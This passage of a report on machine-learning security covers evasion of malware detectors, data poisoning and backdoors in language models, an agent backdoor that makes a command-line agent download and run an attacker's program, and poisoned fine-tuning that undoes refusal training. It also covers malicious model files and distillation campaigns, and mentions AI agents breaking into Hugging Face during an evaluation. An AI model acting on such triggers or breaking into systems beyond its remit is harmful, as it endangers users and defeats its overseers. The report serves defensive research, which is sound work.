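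Adversarial training gives no formal guarantee. The model tends to resist attacks like those it was trained on, but a better search may still find a change that fools it. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) estimate that it takes eight to ten times as much computing as ordinary training. It has still held up better than most alternatives. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 published defences by adapting its attacks to each.

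Certified defences prove that limited changes to an input cannot alter the result. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and a change's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shifts. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. The attack on the linear classifier has a length of 1.58, so this certificate wouldn't cover it. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the output, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks.

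Distance is a poor measure of what malware authors can do, because they can append a lot of harmless material without changing how a program runs. A monotone detector offers a more relevant guarantee, since its score can never fall when someone adds features. To make the toy filter monotone, we would have to ban negative weights. Padding a forged invoice with friendly phrases could then no longer lower its score, but the filter would also lose the −2.5 for a known sender, its best evidence that a message is honest.

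Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested a monotone detector for Android malware, in which adding material to an app can never make it look less malicious. No attack that only added material evaded the detector, but it was less accurate than the same design without the constraint. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 38.4%, against 48.1%. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features.

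### Training on unrealistic attacks

Realistic adversarial examples are slow to produce. In the malware experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, altering a real Windows program and checking that it still ran took about 45 seconds, while changing its feature values directly took 0.002 seconds. They tested whether models trained on the faster but unrealistic examples would resist realistic ones.

For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms and the unrealistic one scrambled letters. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the realistic attack kept related quantities, such as packet count and total bytes sent, consistent with each other. The table shows the percentage of realistically attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

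| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Examples that took little computation to generate helped a little with text, worked completely for botnet traffic and did almost nothing for malware. Generating four times as many didn't help with malware either. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved the features, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. The two botnet attacks scored between 0.88 and 0.97, and on the Neris data both changed the same feature most. The malware attacks scored 0.39, and the realistic one also moved the features much further.

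The 95.2% for malware may be too optimistic, because the same attack supplied both the training examples and the test. Training against synonym attacks also helped against a second synonym attack, but the malware experiment didn't include a second realistic attack. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) later found in *REPLICANT* that the protection from adversarial training on Android malware shrank as attackers became able to make kinds of changes that the defender hadn't trained on. A company that hardens its detector therefore needs to know what its attackers can do, and that knowledge is harder to get than extra computing power.

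### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Hoffman (2021) argued in the CSET report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that defenders face a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose an image classifier tells wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Training it to ignore snow makes it harder to fool but deprives it of a useful clue. If attacks are unlikely, the developer of a self-driving car might reasonably accept some weakness to them in return for fewer ordinary crashes. But a cyber defence model is meant to detect attacks, and hardening it against disguised malware traffic may make it worse at catching the undisguised kind.

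Hoffman expected the conflict to be especially severe in this field. Attackers can keep probing a defence and learn from attacks on similar models. They also produce some of the data that defenders train on. Because malware and networks keep changing, defenders have to keep updating their models, which can undo earlier hardening.

There is good evidence for a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it doesn't always hold. Vassilev and colleagues call it inherent, and the monotone Android detector's guarantee clearly reduced its accuracy. But in the Windows experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on realistic attacks raised accuracy on unaltered files from 90.6% to 91.2%. The same approach lowered accuracy on film reviews from 83.7% to 80.5%. McFadden and colleagues support Hoffman's point about updates. They report that routine retraining restored the accuracy that hardened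 detectors had lost as malware changed, but reduced their robustness. A modified retraining method preserved both, so defenders can apparently avoid at least part of this conflict.

Accuracy on unaltered malware can also be the wrong basis for comparing detectors. When Herzog and colleagues had an attacker modify every malicious app and let the detectors learn from the results, the unconstrained model's F1 score fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, or to 30.3% against a more persistent attacker. The monotone model stayed at 38.4%. Giving up accuracy for robustness is worthwhile if a large share of attackers adapt, but not if hardly any do.

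Hoffman himself raised three objections: changes that fool a detector may break the malware, an intruder has to get through several steps, and vendors combine models with other tools. Microsoft's antivirus service, for example, already used three monotone models alongside other defences. The first objection is weaker now that researchers are better at altering malware without breaking it. The case for layering is stronger, and Hoffman recommended that governments promote diverse and redundant defences.

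Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested a layered defence in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Their system first compared each file with signatures (patterns from known malware), then applied a model to the file's contents, and finally ran suspicious files in an isolated environment to observe their behaviour. The full version was the most robust in almost every test, but it took at least four seconds per file on average. A much faster version caught about 96% of ordinary malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files, but attackers could defeat it by fooling the model alone.

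Signatures in the full system also worked better when they were secret, stopping about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Layers therefore help, but Ponte and colleagues show that a company can lose much of the benefit by tuning the system for speed. Their attacks changed only the files' contents, not their behaviour, so a determined attacker might be harder for the last layer to stop.

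### Malware and intrusion detectors in recent tests

Monitoring a program's behaviour does not fully prevent evasion, because attackers can disguise it too. *Tarallo* (2025) reports attack success rates of up to 99% against models that monitor a program's calls to the operating system, while keeping the malware functional.

Attackers also need less information than many earlier studies assumed. McFadden and colleagues trained an attacking program on a substitute detector and then gave it only the target's verdicts, "malicious" or "benign". It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors. Adversarial training on examples generated by a version of the same program cut the success of two strong attacks to below 17%.

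Herzog and colleagues evaded the detectors that had no monotone guarantee 62.3% of the time on average just by inserting randomly chosen pieces of harmless code, up to 100 per app. An attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded 96.4% of the time. Both figures come from a stress test that used precomputed effects of each insertion on the features. Pierazzi's 2019 study and the two 2026 Android studies share an author, Lorenzo Cavallaro, and the same basic method of transplanting code, so they are not three independent confirmations.

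Attackers who alter network traffic to evade intrusion detectors are restricted because the traffic must still follow network protocols and carry out the attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites practical attacks that succeeded despite these restrictions, and notes that researchers have rarely examined why some model designs fail worse than others.

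*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined detectors that represent computers and their connections as a graph, and found that their developers had not tested them on traffic altered to evade detection. When the paper's own tests added connections around an attack that a detector had already flagged, the detector sometimes stopped flagging it. The results varied with both the detector and the dataset, so a buyer can't infer robustness from the type of model or from a high score on ordinary traffic.

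## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Unlike evasion, it changes the model's weights.

A few mislabelled messages can be enough to poison the toy mail filter. Suppose a fraudster sends the company fake invoices that contain both "urgent" and the odd word "zephyr", then uses a stolen staff account to report them as harmless. The filter gives each one a 0.75 probability of being malicious, but the label is 0, so a training step lowers the number for every word in the message by about 0.075. Honestly labelled mail soon raises the numbers for "invoice" and "urgent" again, but it never contains "zephyr", so that word's number stays low. If the other numbers are unchanged, four steps bring a forged invoice containing "zephyr" down to a probability of 0.69, just under the cut-off of 0.7, while the filter still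 catches other people's forgeries.

The fraudster has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoors separately from targeted poisoning, which makes a model misjudge particular inputs, such as invoices from one supplier, without any trigger. They also list availability poisoning, which lowers the model's overall performance.

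An availability attack has to outweigh honest examples of the same kind, so the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They proved that under smooth, well-behaved training, a would be 2, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. By contrast, clean data hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract a backdoor.

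Large models tolerate a lot of random mislabelling because random errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker chooses poisoned examples that all push the weights the same way. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if enough of their combined influence points towards the same behaviour. Defenders can look for this shared influence.

An attacker with access to a finished model can tamper with the model itself without poisoning any training data. NIST calls this model poisoning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares backdoors planted through a poisoned dataset with one written directly into the weights. Checking the training data can't reveal model poisoning, and poisoned data goes undetected if defenders only check that nobody has altered the model file.

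### What an attacker could buy or edit in 2023

For years, researchers studied the effects of poisoned data while assuming that an attacker could get it into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so.

The first attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older lists were more vulnerable, and in a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains.

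Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images that the domains had once hosted. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't change the captions. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

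The second method uses Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers use snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach each one, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would make that hard in practice. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison.

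Six datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The most popular download tool can check the hash and discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack but also discards many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites routinely resize and recompress images. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order or hold them for a day while editors remove vandalism.

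Neither remedy helps much with a general crawl of the web. A hash shows that a page hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but an attacker may have written the original page.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

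The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

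Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the main stage of training, using perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. When the perplexity of the model's output rose by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

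The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The smallest model was, if anything, the least affected. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes largely overlapped. Varying the amount of clean text for a given model size also made little difference, as the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

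The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, about 20 times higher. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

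That difference is why a constant number matters. One person can write 250 web pages, and a developer who collects more of the web gives that person more places to put them. The toy filter suggests part of the reason for the result, since a million extra honest messages wouldn't change the number for "zephyr". The analogy is imperfect because a language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can gradually erode a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this in a separate test of a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

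Anthropic has argued that the result helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, the attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the training set, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is a fair point about the number of documents, but 420,000 tokens is still very little text by pretraining standards.

The experiment left three large gaps. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues far beyond 13 billion parameters. In pretraining, the team tested only gibberish and language switching, which are simple behaviours that do limited harm. They also didn't put the models through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In fine-tuning, they did test a more harmful behaviour by teaching an existing assistant to answer dangerous requests if a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again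 mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But to poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs access to a much smaller and more closely guarded collection than the public web.

### What the 2026 studies added

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a much more dangerous backdoor, one that would make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data in three rounds, using example answers, human preferences and tasks that a computer could mark.

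One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as what looked like a programmer's note about a routine fix. Documents that imitated a conversation with the agent were much less effective. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned prose.

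| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

A harmful backdoor can survive later training, at least in models of this size. For the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first clean round and 92.7% after the last. This measure counts a success if any of 32 attempts works, which makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger many times but gives higher figures than a single attempt would. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

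This experiment doesn't confirm that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the growth in the table shows the effect of a larger model but not of more clean data. The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. A backdoor is evidently harder to plant when it has to survive further training and set off a specific action. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar difference in fine-tuning, where a fixed trigger and response took fewer than 1,000 examples and a subtler hidden behaviour took about 60,000.

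Several researchers behind the agent experiment, including Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the 2023 or 2025 studies. A separate group, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that larger models lost more of a planted bias when fine-tuned on clean data. They planted a preference for one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before fine-tuning, and 2.6 points more often after it. Their smallest model started with a similar bias and still had 7.4 points of it after fine-tuning.

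Both results may be right. Ordinary web pages and fine-tuning examples can contradict a preference for Boeing, but they are unlikely to contradict a rule about how to respond to a strange file path. The models and the later training also differed. It is too early to say whether larger models generally retain the effects of poisoned data more or less than smaller ones do.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an attacker could get text into a training set by posting comments on other people's websites. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and simulated the attack without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance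 that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. But these comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text. Some sites would also block automated posting. Comments are therefore a plausible way to poison training data, but the estimate does not show that posting 6,300 of them would plant a backdoor.

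### Model files, libraries and retrieval stores

Most companies download a model instead of pretraining their own, connect it to other people's software and perhaps fine-tune it. An attacker can interfere at each of these steps. Some of the easiest attacks don't involve the model's behaviour.

Many model files use pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored data, which Python runs when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that connect to the attacker's computer before anyone uses the model, without altering the model's weights. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and left them partly broken, so the site's scanner failed to flag them. Python runs the instructions in order, so the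 malicious ones at the start ran before the damaged part caused an error. The files looked more like a test than an active attack campaign, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report.

Three months later, ReversingLabs found the same trick in an attack on developers. Three packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software, posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. They contained model files with code for stealing information about the user's machine. Developers had downloaded the packages about 1,600 times.

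A compromised library can reach many more victims, because companies update popular libraries automatically. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many companies. These versions searched each machine for passwords and cloud account keys. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the intrusion to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had already compromised. This was an ordinary attack on a software supplier, except that programs that connect to AI services tend to hold valuable keys. Platforms that host models are also targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as the evaluator METR reported in August.

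An assistant that looks things up before answering can also be attacked through its retrieval store, the collection of documents it searches, such as a company's manuals or past correspondence. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. A large store gives little protection, because the attacker writes documents that match the question closely enough for the search to rank them at the top. This isn't strictly training-data poisoning, since the model's weights don't change, and deleting the documents removes the problem. Planted documents can also carry hidden instructions, which makes them a route for prompt injection.

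Attackers can also poison a model through a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and an AI developer adjusts a model to fit them. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. A company that fine-tunes on customer conversations, or on examples that contractors write, should therefore control who can add to them. Researchers have studied the effects of poisoned fine-tuning data much more than how likely an outsider is to succeed in inserting it.

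### What each defence can prove

Companies can check the data, the file or the finished model, and each check answers a different question.

| Defence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | That particular documents look like poison | That the remaining documents are clean |
| Signing a model | That the file is the one the signer released | That the signer's model was sound |
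| A safer file format | That the file has no place for code that runs on loading | That the weights contain no backdoor |
| Provenance records | Where data came from and whether it has changed since, if the records are honest | That the original source was trustworthy |
| An AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier has listed | That the list is complete or the components safe |
| Scanning for backdoors | That a backdoor exists, if the scan finds it | That none exists |

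Filtering works best when poison looks strange. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about brands. The prose that Hu and colleagues used would be hard to tell from genuine technical writing. Lamerton and Roger caught poisoned conversations by having a model read a sample of the training data, but at least 3% of that data was poisoned. A random sample would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens. Some poison may evade every filter of this kind. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues describe an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

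A digital signature solves a narrower problem more reliably. The developer signs the model file with a secret key, and customers use a matching public key to check that nobody has altered it since. This check would detect a backdoor added to a copy on a download site. It wouldn't help if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text, and customers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. An attacker who steals the key, or gets into the system that builds the file before signing, can also produce a valid signature.

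Of the defenses listed, safer file formats probably give the most protection for the least effort. The most common, safetensors, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, so the file contains no instructions to run. That is better than trying to make pickle safe. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had a restricted loading mode intended to block malicious code, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed that a crafted file could bypass it, a flaw they had fixed in a newer version. Even with safetensors, a company has to avoid running any separate program that comes with the model.

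A provenance record documents where a dataset or model came from and what people have done to it. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software libraries in a system. Both save time after an attack, though neither prevents one. When news of the LiteLLM compromise came out, a company with a good list could search it for the affected systems instead of inspecting every project. Datasets are harder to list usefully than libraries. An entry reading "Common Crawl, December 2025" identifies the archive but doesn't help anyone find 250 poisoned pages in it.

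Backdoor scanners search a finished model for inputs that produce suspiciously different behaviour, or for unusual patterns in its internal activity. The number of possible triggers is enormous, and a poisoned model can behave normally on inputs without a trigger. In the agent experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean model 58.3%, so a company that ran only such tests would not notice the poisoning.

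Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in controlling what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the malicious command has to run somewhere, and the company can confine the agent to an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. This argument is persuasive for agents, because the defender doesn't need to find the poison. These controls help less with a model that gives biased advice, because there is no command to block.

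### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

The main government advice on this subject is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2025. It covers three risks: a compromised supply of data, deliberately poisoned data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data its model learned from. The agencies recommend that organisations track where data came from, check hashes, sign approved versions, encrypt data and restrict who can change it. They describe both attacks that Carlini and colleagues had found, and warn that a general web crawl is riskier because no trusted curator has checked it.

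Most of this is sensible, and it suits a company that trains a model on its own records. Hashes and signatures will show if someone alters those records in storage. The advice is weaker for data that was already bad when it arrived, where the agencies suggest looking for anomalies and asking suppliers to vouch for their data. A supplier who has crawled billions of pages can't honestly promise that none of them is malicious. The guidance came out five months before the 250-document result, which made it harder to rely on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

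There is little research on how well such measures work for openly shared models. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Greenwich review commissioned by the British government, screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. It also reviewed 172 documents from cyber agencies, standards bodies and similar organisations, and analysed activity on Hugging Face and on GitHub, where programmers share code. The small share of academic records that qualified reflects the breadth of the search as much as the state of the field. The fact that official and industry documents outnumbered qualifying academic studies by four to one is a stronger sign that academic research is scarce.

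The review found significant gaps in the evidence, particularly on upstream governance, or how the people who produce and maintain open models control what goes into them. A company that downloads a model depends on those people for nearly everything it can't check itself, including the choice of training data and the security of the account that publishes the file. The company can require the safetensors format and a valid signature, but there is little research to help it judge which projects are well run.

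## What a model's answers reveal: copied behaviour and leaked training data

A model's answers can reveal a good deal about its weights and training data, even if the weights are on a well-guarded server, because every answer depends on both. Model extraction means reproducing a model, or learning its parameters, from its answers to queries. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, with or without permission. Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and training-data extraction is an attempt to make the model repeat that data. All of these need only queries. In weight theft, the thief copies the weights file through an intrusion, an insider or a supplier and gets the original model, whereas distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the original.

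### Solving for the weights

Suppose the company sold access to its toy mail filter, and the service returned an exact probability for any message. A customer could convert each probability p back into the filter's total with the formula z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A message from an unknown sender with neither "invoice" nor "urgent" in it scores 0.269, which gives a total of −1, the filter's starting value. Adding "invoice" raises the score to 0.550 and the total to 0.2, so the word has a weight of 1.2. Two more messages, one with only "urgent" and one from a known sender, give the other two weights.

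A linear model with n weights and an intercept has n + 1 unknowns. Each exact answer supplies one linear equation, so n + 1 answers are enough to find them all, provided that no equation can be derived from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Rounding the answers gives little protection. If the mail filter reported only two decimal places, the customer would still calculate weights of 1.20, 0.91 and −2.48, close to the true values of 1.2, 0.9 and −2.5. Copying a filter that returned only "blocked" or "delivered" would take longer, because the customer would have to search for messages close to the cut-off.

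The last layer of a large language model is linear. It takes a list of h numbers, which the earlier layers compute from the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so full lists of scores vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts produce them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected more than h such lists, counted the independent directions to learn h, and then calculated W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

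The services they attacked didn't return full lists of scores, but OpenAI's reported the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could therefore raise each token in turn until its probability was reported. For less than $20, the team recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also learned h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. After the team contacted them, OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported. The attack recovered only one of many layers, far less than a working copy would need, but it proved that a convenient API feature can leak exact parameters.

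### Training a model on a rival's answers

A company that wants a rival model's capabilities can collect that model's answers and train a student model to give similar ones. The rival model's last layer would be of little use to it. For each prompt x and answer y from the rival model, called the teacher, the training program adjusts the student's weights to lower −log p(y | x), which makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answer. The two models can have completely different architectures.

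CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a teacher model: producing new training examples, supplying chains of thought, cleaning data and grading the student's attempts. Chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, are especially valuable because the student can learn from them how to reach an answer. Many US developers hide them for that reason. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it.

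OpenAI began drawing attention to unauthorised distillation in early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to a House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs and found ways around its access restrictions, according to a quotation in Just Security. Google reported that a single campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract chains of thought, but didn't say who was responsible.

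Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more in about six weeks, through more than 25,000 accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then named seven labs. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

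| Lab | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count; ran its own reselling service |
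| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

These figures can't be added together because they cover different periods, and Alibaba's June figure overlaps with its September one. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already harvested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One person who thought he was using DeepSeek thereby sent live credentials for a Russian government database to an American company.

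Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the records it linked to Moonshot matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. This evidence is much better than guesswork, but outsiders can't check most of it, and Anthropic gains commercially if governments restrict its competitors.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named StepFun and five firms that were also on Anthropic's list, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory contains at least one careless mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5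 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory "groundless" and a "case of double standards", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. That is true of the method, but it doesn't answer the allegations about false identities and stolen payment details. The companies have said little, and Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. Two months earlier, US officials had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation.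 Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

### How much the students gained

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". But the effort put into a campaign is weak evidence of how much the companies gained from it. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company couldn't precisely quantify them.

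CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens thought to make up the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model. An equal split among the three labs would give each about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning data, not the orders of magnitude more that CNAS claims. At the same rate, DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. The much larger counts from September strengthen CNAS's general argument in the cases of Alibaba and Moonshot.

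CNAS concedes that properly measuring how much distillation helped would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that no analyst has the means to do this. Chinese models do better on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent with heavy distillation but equally consistent with a decision to focus on skills that sell. Distillation very probably helped these labs, since several kept paying for it and adapted quickly when Anthropic blocked them. It is unknown how far behind they would be without it.

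### Hard cases for the word "theft"

"Theft" describes some of this conduct much better than the rest, but American officials often use the word for all of it, and the main bill before Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

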